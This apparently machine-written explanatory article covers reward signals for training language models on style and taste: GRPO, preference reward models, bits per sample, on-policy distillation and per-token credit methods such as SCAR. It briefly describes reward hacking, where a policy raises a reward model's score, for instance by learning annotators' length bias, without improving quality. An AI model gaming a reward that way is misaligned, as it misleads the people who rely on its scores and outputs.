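# Sparse and ambiguous reward signals in training language models for style, taste and other subjective qualities

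## Training signals for language models: dense, sparse and ambiguous

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are units of text, such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. To produce a text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. A training signal is the information used to decide which way to adjust them.

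For mathematics and programming, developers can often get this information from a program that checks the answer. For style, voice and taste, they depend mostly on people's opinions. They usually get one opinion about a whole text, and another reader might well disagree. These are two separate problems, sparsity and ambiguity. A signal is sparse if it gives one value for a whole response, and dense if it gives a separate value or target for each token or short span. It is ambiguous if nothing settles its correct value, because competent judges disagree or because nobody has stated the standard, and clear otherwise.

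### Learning from example texts

Developers train a language model to answer requests such as "Write a very short story about a man who returns a library book forty years late" only after pre-training. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, raise the probability of the token that actually follows, which is called next-token prediction. The resulting model is fluent, but it continues text and doesn't reliably answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pre-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with stray facts about gambling law and the calendar. Such a model might continue the library-book prompt with a list of further writing exercises.

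Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by repeating next-token prediction on responses worth imitating. When a hired writer answers the prompt with a 500-token story, the story supplies 500 targets, one for each position. If the man in the story is "ashamed" at the desk, and the model had given "ashamed" a probability of 2 percent and "nervous" 30 percent, training shifts probability to "ashamed" from "nervous" and every other word. The signal is as dense as it could be, but it treats one acceptable story as the only correct one, even though "nervous" may have been just as good.

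Xiao and Zhu (2026) argue in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on pairs of instruction and response misses tone, style and subjective quality, because people find such preferences hard to encode in that form. That seems a little strong, since a well-written example does carry a tone. But the example doesn't include a worse response for contrast. According to Lambert, fine-tuning shows the model a specific response to learn, while preference training shows it what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

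### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model itself writes the texts used for training. Researchers call the model the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the prompt and the text so far. Each complete text it writes for a prompt is a response (or, in some papers, a rollout, completion or episode). Each response receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For text, as Xiao and Zhu describe, the reward is usually zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole score.

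The standard way to use the score is a policy gradient step. For each token $y_t$ of the response, the weights $\theta$ change according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text already written and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights in to make the token more probable. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than the average expected for its prompt. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. If every story scored between 5 and 7 and the average were not subtracted, training would raise the probability of every story the policy wrote, good or bad, and noise in the updates would make it slow to learn which stories were better.

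The average has to come from somewhere. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In its simplest form, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

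Say the policy writes four library-book stories, and they score 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 1.0, so the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.4 and −0.6. The policy moves towards the first story and away from the last two, and the second has no effect. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Learning therefore depends a good deal on reward variance, the spread of rewards across the policy's own likely responses to a prompt. DeepSeek's original version also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Lambert notes that this enlarges the advantages on prompts whose responses scored nearly alike, and a later variant drops the division.

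The first story's +1.0 applies to all of its tokens, so a weak second sentence is rewarded as much as a good last line. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) contrasts this with process supervision, in which each intermediate step earns its own reward and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. Without such steps, it is hard to tell which parts of a response earned its score, a problem called credit assignment. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) traces this problem to rewards that come only when the text is complete. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, gives each token its own advantage by training a second network to predict the eventual reward from every point in the text, but that network still has to learn from scores that arrive at the end.

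### Where the score comes from

In mathematics, the score can be a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by an objective check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If one of eight attempts is correct, the simple formula above gives it an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others −0.125.

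The library-book story has no reference answer, so developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Lambert describes the intuition behind this method, which is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The method is also coarse. Some early projects had annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a winner and a loser before training.

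Policy gradients need a number for each new response, and annotators can't read every story the policy writes. So developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is typically a language model with an added output layer that turns the prompt and the finished response into a single score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

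Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points about 95 percent. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the annotator's choice, which pushes the chosen story's score up and the rejected story's score down. This push is strongest when the formula gave that choice a low probability. Although the reward model learns from pairs, once trained it scores each response alone, and those scores are used in the policy gradient step. Developers also use AI judges, which are general language models prompted to score or compare responses. Another option is a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

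The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to another story's reward. The comparisons are limited in the same way. Lambert points out that the "chosen" text in a pair is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong or dull. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) criticises methods that treat a preference as if it were a verifiable reward, arguing that preference data specify only relative judgements, not the absolute correctness of a text.

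A reward model approximates the judgments of its annotators, who are a sample of readers. Training a policy hard against it can raise the measured reward without raising the quality that the reward is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

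### Density and ambiguity

*On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain what sparse feedback leaves out. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the player learns who won each game but never which moves decided it. Supervised fine-tuning is more like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice seldom reaches. In on-policy distillation, the company's preferred method, the student model writes its own texts and a stronger teacher model grades every token, much as a chess engine labels each move from blunder to brilliant. The grade compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the token, and penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns a much lower probability than the student does.

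In one example, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and misses that the ice melts. The tokens that begin the misleading phrases get heavy penalties, while the wrong answer at the end gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier text. These per-token penalties give much better credit assignment than a single zero for the whole response.

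Thinking Machines call this reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low penalty always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher model. This qualification matters for taste because the signal, though dense and clear, only measures how closely the student matches the teacher. If the teacher tends to end stories with a sentimental reconciliation, the student is rewarded, token by token, for doing the same.

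An example of ambiguity comes from Lambert, who asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and then asked readers which was better. One poem keeps to tidy rhymed couplets, while the other is looser and makes use of the fish's three-second memory. He contrasts this choice with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. No such answer settles which poem is better, and reading them for longer or more carefully might not settle it either.

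The table places five signals by both properties.

| Signal | Values per response | What settles the right value |
|---|---|---|
| A checked maths answer | One (sparse) | A reference answer (clear) |
| A teacher model's token probabilities | One per token (dense) | The teacher's own probabilities (clear, about the teacher) |
| An editor's line comments | One every few lines (fairly dense) | That editor's judgement, which another editor may not share (ambiguous) |
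| A preference between two stories | One for the pair (sparse) | That reader's judgement, which another reader may not share (ambiguous) |
| An author's collected works | One target per token (dense) | The published text (clear, about that author only) |

Sparsity and ambiguity both come in degrees, and ambiguity also varies within a row. If one of two library-book stories breaks off in mid-sentence, nearly everyone will choose the other. Choosing is harder when both stories are competent. Some features of style can also be checked exactly. Lambert cites a prompt for a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, which a short program can verify. He also thought the poem that followed the rule was better than one written without it, which is a subjective judgment that the program can't check.

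Most judgements of style and taste still end up sparse and ambiguous. They are sparse partly because a flat opening may turn out to be deliberate once the reader reaches the end of a story, so it is natural to wait until then and judge the story as a whole. Annotators also take much less time to choose between two texts than to mark up both. The judgements are ambiguous because no reference answer exists and the standard is mostly in people's heads. Xiao and Zhu remark that people often cannot express their own preferences precisely, which makes it hard to write the standard down even for one reader, let alone for several who disagree.

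Making an ambiguous signal denser does not make it less ambiguous. A developer could ask a judge to score each sentence of the library-book story from 1 to 10, which would make credit assignment easier. But a reader who dislikes understatement would score the ending lower than one who likes it, and the policy would still be trained on one reader's taste, only in finer detail. Detailed feedback can also mislead. Zhang describes robotics methods that reward a simulated robot at every step based on its straight-line distance from a goal, although a straight path to the goal rarely exists.

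Making a signal less ambiguous also doesn't make it denser. Suppose 200 readers compare two of the stories and 130 prefer the first. The value is now fairly well established, at least for those 200 readers, but it is still one value for two complete stories and doesn't show which sentences led readers to their choice. A rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score a response, can also reduce disagreement, though somebody has to choose the criteria.

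The teacher model and the collected works both provide a dense, clear signal, but it measures how closely a story matches what the teacher or the author would have written, rather than how good it is. That suits a publisher who wants a pastiche of a particular novelist. Someone who wants a good new story still has to decide which teacher or author to imitate, and competent judges will disagree about that as well.

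## How much a model learns from one score per response

A pass/fail score tells the policy one of two things, however long the response was. Information theory measures how much that is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, and an answer that anyone could have guessed carries less. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's attempts at a problem pass the check, one verdict carries on average

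$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when half the attempts pass. It falls to 0.54 when one attempt in eight passes, and to about 0.0002 when one in 100,000 does.

The blog post *bits per sample* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training for a one-token answer. Supervised training gives the model the right token, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. A less likely token therefore carries more information, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 carries almost 17 bits. To learn by reinforcement that "The sky is" should continue with "blue", an untrained model would have to try one wrong word after another until it found the right one.

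The gap between learning from an example and learning from a pass/fail score grows with the length of the text, because every token in an example is a separate target. Text datasets usually carry about 1 bit per token for a trained model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. At that rate, the 500-token library-book story carries about 500 bits as an example to imitate, but at most 1 bit as a response graded pass or fail.

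The ratio is far higher for long reasoning, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that each token carries up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training, and about 3 bits for most of it, once the model can predict much of the text. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, so a verdict on the answer gave it less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent working through a long programming task might write a million tokens before getting a verdict. Stories are much shorter. Unless the policy reasons at length before writing, the ratio for a short story is in the hundreds, which makes style an easier case in this respect than the tasks that worry Ord.

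All these figures are upper limits because, as Ord points out, a model may not absorb everything a signal offers. He adds that a graded score can carry more information than a pass or fail. A judge who marks stories from 1 to 10 could in principle convey 3.3 bits per story. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way, but even a little grading can help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model of under a billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, and compared three rewards while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. In every repetition, the reward that counted only exact matches did worse than the two that gave partial credit, even when the results were measured by exact matches. The paper suggests that partial credit spreads the scores within each group more widely, though it doesn't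 establish this.

A preference between two stories is also a yes-or-no answer, so it carries at most one bit about the pair. The reward model gives every new story a decimal score, but these scores add no information about the annotators' taste beyond what their choices provided. With 50,000 comparisons, that is at most 50,000 bits, however many stories the model scores. Anything else the model has learned about writing comes from its pre-training.

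### Testing the count with small adapters

If one score per response conveys so little, a policy should need very few adjustable numbers to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ of a model and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. At rank 1, the correction to each matrix is a single column times a single row. This gives the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B about 3 million trainable parameters in total.

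In one experiment the company trained this model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, that is 320,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 correction. Earlier research had found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the correction had more than enough capacity, and it reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank corrections fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The company also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million responses, and predicted that a low-rank correction could reproduce its training.

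The company backs the one-bit figure with a short derivation. A policy gradient update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the policy and the text it wrote, and would be the same under any reward. So anything the update reveals about the unknown reward function $R$ has to come through the advantage $A$:

$$I(\text{update};R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here $I$ is the information the update gives about $R$, $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the advantage before the score arrives, and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. With two possible values, the limit is one bit. The company adds that it may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could get more from each episode.

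The success of rank 1 fits this argument but doesn't prove it. If the number of bits in the reward decided how large a correction has to be, a denser reward should need a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this in 54 training runs on maths problems. The runs gave one reward per response, per reasoning step or per token, and used ranks from 1 to 256 as well as full training. Rank 1 did about as well as full training under all three rewards. The test used one small model and only 100 held-out problems, so it could have missed a modest effect.

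Denser rewards raised accuracy less than one reward per response did. From a starting accuracy of about 0.38, the policy with one reward per response reached 0.55 at rank 1, while the policy with a reward for every token, supplied by a teacher model, reached 0.43. Rewards for each step raised accuracy to nearly 0.5, but then the policy began writing more and more steps without ever giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero. The comparison slightly disadvantages the token-level rewards, because the teacher's own responses averaged twice the length the student was allowed. Each run with one reward per response used only 1,600 responses, so at most 1,600 bits of reward information were enough to raise accuracy by about 17 points.

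### What a teacher adds to every token

The per-token reward in that project came from on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines implement as a small change to reinforcement learning. As the student writes, the program records the log-probability it gave each token. The teacher then processes the same text in a single pass, without writing anything, and the program reads off the log-probability the teacher would have given each of those tokens. The advantage of token $y_t$ is the difference between the two:

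$$A_t = \log \pi_{T}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. An ordinary policy gradient step then uses $A_t$ for each token instead of one $A$ for the whole response.

Suppose the student writes that the man at the library desk was "nervous", a word to which it gave a probability of 30 percent and the teacher would have given 3 percent. With natural logarithms, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the student gave the next word 10 percent and the teacher 40 percent, the advantage is +1.4. The average of $-A_t$ over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they agree. The method can score each token before the whole text is finished, so it also works on unfinished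 responses.

To measure how much the denser signal helps, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pre-trained model from Alibaba, on maths problems with reinforcement learning. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, in under 10 gradient steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, since it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches.

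The method worked even with a single problem. The company trained the base model on one randomly chosen question about a limit, for 20 steps of 256 responses each, and the model came close to the teacher's AIME score. The model evidently learned a good deal about how to reason in general from the teacher's probabilities over thousands of different attempts at the problem, whereas it could have learned very little from one reference answer.

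Alibaba's own figures support this. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's texts and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. The report also measured how often at least one of 64 attempts at a problem was correct. Reinforcement learning left that figure at 90.0 percent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent, so the student seems to have learned solutions it hadn't been finding before.

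### Copying is cheaper than searching

In the comparison of 10 steps with 70, the teacher was the model produced by the 70 steps. Anyone starting with only the base model would have had to run the reinforcement learning first and then the distillation. Distillation reduced the computation needed to copy a way of solving problems that reinforcement learning had already found. Thinking Machines similarly say that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search, trying small variations on strategies to find out which ones work, while a student can skip the intermediate strategies and learn the last one. They compare this with science, where a result that took years to find may take an hour to teach. As in the 10-step comparison, the GPU hours for Qwen3 leave out the training of its teacher.

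Later experiments have the same arrangement. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used a variant of the method to raise a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 10 percent to above 41 percent in 150 updates, while GRPO reached only about 25 percent in the same number. The teacher had already been trained with 105 steps of GRPO on the same kind of task. A dense signal doesn't always make training stable. On a set of logic puzzles, performance under ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first and then collapsed midway through training.

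*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the teacher's earlier training matters. One student learned from an unmodified larger teacher, and another learned from the same teacher after it had been trained with reinforcement learning on the target problems. Each of these students trained first on texts written by its own teacher and then through on-policy distillation. A third student trained directly on the problems with GRPO, without a teacher.

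| Student and test | Teacher before reinforcement learning | No teacher, direct GRPO | Teacher after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 71.5% | 75.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 87.5% | 87.9% | 91.2% |

Both teachers gave an equally dense signal. But on maths, the student whose teacher hadn't been trained on these problems scored about four points lower than the student that got only a pass or fail per response. On programming, those two students' scores were too close to separate. The Llama teacher had almost nine times as many parameters as its student, so size didn't make up for the missing training. A signal for every token is only as useful as what the teacher has learned about the task, and in these experiments the trained teacher had learned it from sparse rewards.

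### Few relevant bits and many irrelevant ones

Some bits are more useful than others, but counting them treats them all the same. Ord concedes that success or failure nearly always matters to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which a model has to predict in pre-training, matters very little. *Bits per sample* makes the same concession and gives an example of information that no amount of training can turn into skill. The right ending to "Bob's favorite color is" depends on Bob, but the model still adjusts its weights towards whatever someone happened to write.

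Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They devised a correction even smaller than rank 1, in which many weight matrices share the same few trainable numbers, and used it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 13 trainable numbers, stored in 26 bytes, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent on a set of school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached 83 percent, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They report that the model scored 76 percent before this training, but a table elsewhere in the paper uses a baseline of 88 percent from another group's evaluation. The gain from reinforcement learning is 15 points over the first baseline and 3 over the second, though the 8-point gap between the two kinds of training doesn't depend on the baseline.

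Their explanation is that reinforcement learning separates signal from noise. A policy's solutions to the same problem differ in hundreds of ways, most of them accidental. Features that help to get the answer right appear more often in high-scoring solutions, so the updates that favour them add up, while the updates for accidental features cancel because those features appear equally often in good and bad solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, a worked example has no score attached, so the model cannot distinguish the method from incidental wording and has to store both. On this view, a pass or fail provides very little information, but all of it is relevant to the goal.

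That explains why sparse rewards can work so well, though they don't always. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 15 steps on a benchmark with automatic checks, and its average reward on the hard problems rose only from 0.311 to 0.314. One pass through worked examples raised it to 0.785. The authors acknowledge that 15 steps is very few. But the base model was already earning some reward, and it still learned much less from the relevant information in those rewards than from examples full of incidental detail.

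It may be possible to make a signal both dense and relevant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student on the difference between a teacher model before and after reinforcement learning. This should remove from the signal most of the habits the teacher already had and leave what it learned from the rewards. A small teacher could then help a larger student, since the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's weaknesses.

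### The same argument applied to taste

The argument for a few relevant bits depends on the score measuring the goal. An exact-match check on a maths answer nearly does this, but a preference between two stories does it less well, especially when readers disagree.

The cancelling that Morris and colleagues describe removes only accidents unrelated to the score. If annotators tend to choose the longer of two stories, length turns up more often among the high scores, and over thousands of responses the updates in favour of length add up as reliably as those in favour of a good ending. A mistaken preference that many annotators share therefore gives the policy gradient a clear signal, and the policy may learn it quickly.

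The per-token bits, however, look more useful for style than for maths. It hardly matters whether a worked solution says "so" or "therefore", and a model that learns to predict the choice has learned nothing about maths. In a novelist's prose, small choices like this are a large part of what readers recognise as the style. The names and plots in the novelist's books are incidental to the style, and next-token prediction trains the model on them too. But a larger share of each example is relevant than in maths, so the maths results probably understate how much a model can learn about style by imitation.

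None of the experiments here measured style or taste. They scored maths, programming, logic puzzles and factual questions, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to creative writing. The closest experiment is from Thinking Machines, which trained an assistant on internal company documents. This training lowered the assistant's score for following instructions from 85 to 79 percent. On-policy distillation, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, raised the score to 83 percent, and the assistant kept what it had learned from the documents. The company suggests using the method to teach tone of voice too, but this benchmark uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

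Copying also requires a teacher whose outputs are already good. For maths, reinforcement learning could produce that teacher because a program could check any number of attempts with very little compute. A developer who wants stories better than any existing model writes has no such teacher, and has to use readers' judgements to find such stories. If the policy ends a story with restraint once in 200 attempts, someone has to read about 200 stories to find one such ending, and then has to prefer it. A reward model could judge the stories instead, but this works only if it scores such endings highly.

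## Spreading one judgement over the words of a response

Suppose the policy writes a 300-word version of the library-book story. It opens well, with the man rehearsing his excuse on the library steps. The middle is full of clichés, including a heart that pounds like a drum. At the end, the librarian stamps the book without looking up. A reward model gives the story 0.4, and the average for the prompt is 1.0. GRPO applies the advantage of −0.6 to all of the story's roughly 400 tokens, so training makes the rehearsed excuse less likely along with the pounding heart.

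Such undeserved penalties mostly cancel out over enough stories, but the policy has to write all those stories and the reward model has to score them. Several research groups have tried to reduce the number of stories needed by dividing each score among the words of the response before training on it.

### Attention weights

The simplest division gives every token an equal share, here 0.001. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more selective method, Attention Based Credit. A reward model is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It combines information from all the tokens to produce its score, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes. The method takes these weights from the network's last layer and gives token $t$ the reward $\alpha_t r$, where $\alpha_t$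 is its weight and $r$ is the score. The weights add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to $r$. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

Chan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, which puts the whole score on the last token. With the new method, average reward during training was 8.32 instead of 7.21 for GPT-2, a small model, writing positive film reviews, 9.18 instead of 9.03 for a 6-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, and 6.55 instead of 5.78 for a 7-billion-parameter model answering requests. On the reviews, the new method reached ordinary training's best level in fewer than half as many steps. On the requests, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers 69 percent of the time.

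Splitting the reward equally across tokens also worked surprisingly well. It lowered the average reward on reviews to 6.60, but it reached 6.44 on requests, most of the way to the attention-based result. When the researchers forced the reviews to be longer, up to 160 tokens, ordinary training often collapsed, while every method that gave a reward at each token stayed stable. Equal shares don't identify which words mattered, so some of the benefit must come from rewards arriving earlier.

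Attention weights are never negative, so every token in the library-book story gets a positive share of its positive score. If the reward model's attention falls mostly on the pounding heart, that cliché gets the largest reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the good and bad parts of a text alike when attention highlights both.

### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, allow for negative shares. They treat the parts of a text as players in a cooperative game and use the Shapley value, a standard way to divide what a team earns among its members. The credit of part $i$ is

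$$c_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all $N$ parts, $S$ is a selection that leaves out part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score the reward model gives when only the parts in $S$ remain and blanks replace the rest. The formula imagines adding the parts one at a time, measures how much the score changes when part $i$ arrives, and averages this over every possible order.

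Here are some invented scores for the library-book story, divided into three parts.

| Parts kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Opening | 0.6 |
| Middle | −0.6 |
| Ending | 0 |
| Opening and middle | 0 |
| Opening and ending | 1.0 |
| Middle and ending | −0.6 |
| Whole story | 0.4 |

The middle lowers the score by 0.6 whenever it is added, so its credit is −0.6. The ending adds 0.4 if the opening is already there and nothing if it isn't. The opening comes before the ending in half of the possible orders, so the ending's credit is 0.2. The opening adds 0.6 when it comes before the ending and 1.0 when it comes after, so its credit is the average, 0.8. SCAR places each credit on the last token of its part and gives every other token zero, so the token rewards sum to the original 0.4.

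In an example from the paper, the word "moving" in a film review gets a reward of +4.0, while every word of "disturbing to sit through" gets a negative reward. Attention Based Credit instead puts much of the same review's reward on the final full stop.

The calculation takes a lot of compute, since twenty sentences have over a million possible combinations. SCAR therefore groups neighbouring parts and scores far fewer combinations. It also divides longer texts into phrases or sentences instead of tokens. With phrases, it produced more reward per GPU hour on summaries than the other methods, but with single tokens it did worse than Attention Based Credit.

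The reward model may not be able to score a text full of blanks. Zhang, who co-wrote SCAR, criticises earlier methods because they score unfinished texts, which are unlike anything in a reward model's training data. A story with blanks is hardly closer to that data. Cao and colleagues do list among their assumptions that the reward model can score such texts.

They tested SCAR on the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues, though with a smaller model for the summaries. Zhang reports the reward on held-out prompts after training, averaged over five runs:

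| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention Based Credit | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Answers to requests | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR came first on every task. But on requests, dividing the score equally among the words or by attention weights did worse than leaving it all at the end, whereas Chan and colleagues found the opposite. The measures differ, and an average over training favours a method that learns quickly even if it finishes no higher.

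AI judges favored SCAR less strongly than the reward models did, preferring it to ordinary training in 61 percent of comparisons on summaries and 56 percent on requests. On summaries, SCAR's reward was 2.75 points higher, which would correspond to a win rate of about 94 percent under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model wasn't trained on the judge's preferences, so the two rates needn't match, but much of the extra reward may not reflect better quality.

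### Sentences before tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether finer credit is better at all. An annotator's preference is noisy and concerns a whole response, and they argue that dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. People tend to notice whether a sentence is right, helpful or rude, while a single token often means little by itself. The method therefore divides the score among sentences first and then within each sentence:

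$$r_{s,t}=\omega_s\,c_{s,t}\,R$$

$R$ is the score, $\omega_s$ is the share of sentence $s$, and $c_{s,t}$ is the share of token $t$ within that sentence. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total is again $R$.

The method estimates each sentence's influence by deleting one word at a time from it, up to three times, and recording how the reward and the model's internal representation of the sentence change. A formula from bargaining theory then turns these influences into sentence shares, to try to keep one striking sentence from getting nearly all the credit. A small network trained alongside the policy sets the shares within each sentence. Training uses the shares to scale the response's advantage up or down at each token, within limits.

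These shares are all positive, as attention weights are, so if the library-book story has an advantage of −0.6, training lowers the probability of both the opening and the clichés, though by different amounts.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, their method beat ordinary training by about 53 percent to 37, with the rest tied. It beat Attention Based Credit by 51.5 to 38, and SCAR by only about 48 to 43. They also tested versions that divided the reward only among sentences or only among tokens. The full method beat both, but its margin was bigger over the sentence version when GPT-4o-mini judged and over the token version when a reward model judged. Stability is a stronger argument for using sentences, because the token version was more likely to become unstable early in training at high learning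 rates.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Redistribution changes when the policy receives its rewards, but it needn't change which policy is best. Xiao and Zhu give the general result, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 for a technique called potential-based reward shaping. It attaches a number, the potential $\Phi$, to each stage of an unfinished text and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step. Leaving out the discount factor, which is normally 1 for text, the new reward is

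$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text written before step $t$. When these rewards are added up over a response, every potential in between cancels:

$$\sum_t r'_t=\sum_t r_t+\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

All responses to a prompt start from that same prompt, and the potential at the end can be fixed at zero. Every response's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best response stays the same.

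The Shapley credits fit this pattern if the potential is 0 at the prompt, 0.8 after the opening, 0.2 after the middle and 0 at the end. The potential then changes by +0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. Adding the score of 0.4 to the last change makes it +0.2, so the three rewards match the Shapley credits.

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both use this theorem to show that their methods preserve the best policy. Their potentials depend on the finished story's outcome, which is slightly outside the theorem's usual conditions, but the conclusion also follows because the shares add up to the original score. The guarantee doesn't directly cover Chen et al.'s training rule, because that rule scales advantages instead of adding rewards and preserves only the average advantage over a response.

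If the best policy is the same, any gain must come from getting closer to it in the time available. All three groups used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which relies on a second network's predictions of the eventual reward. If the penalty for the clichés arrives at the end of the middle section, the network doesn't have to predict it after that point, and training doesn't penalize the ending for it. Chan and colleagues found that their method considerably reduced this network's errors.

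None of these methods adds information about what makes a story good. SCAR gets more out of a reward model by having it score many versions of the same text, but those scores still rest on the same annotators' comparisons. If the annotators liked sentimental reconciliations, the policy will learn to write them sooner when the score is better divided. Chen and colleagues concede that redistribution can't correct a faulty reward model. Chan and colleagues warn that it might worsen reward hacking, though they saw no sign of this in limited tests.

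### A reader with a pencil

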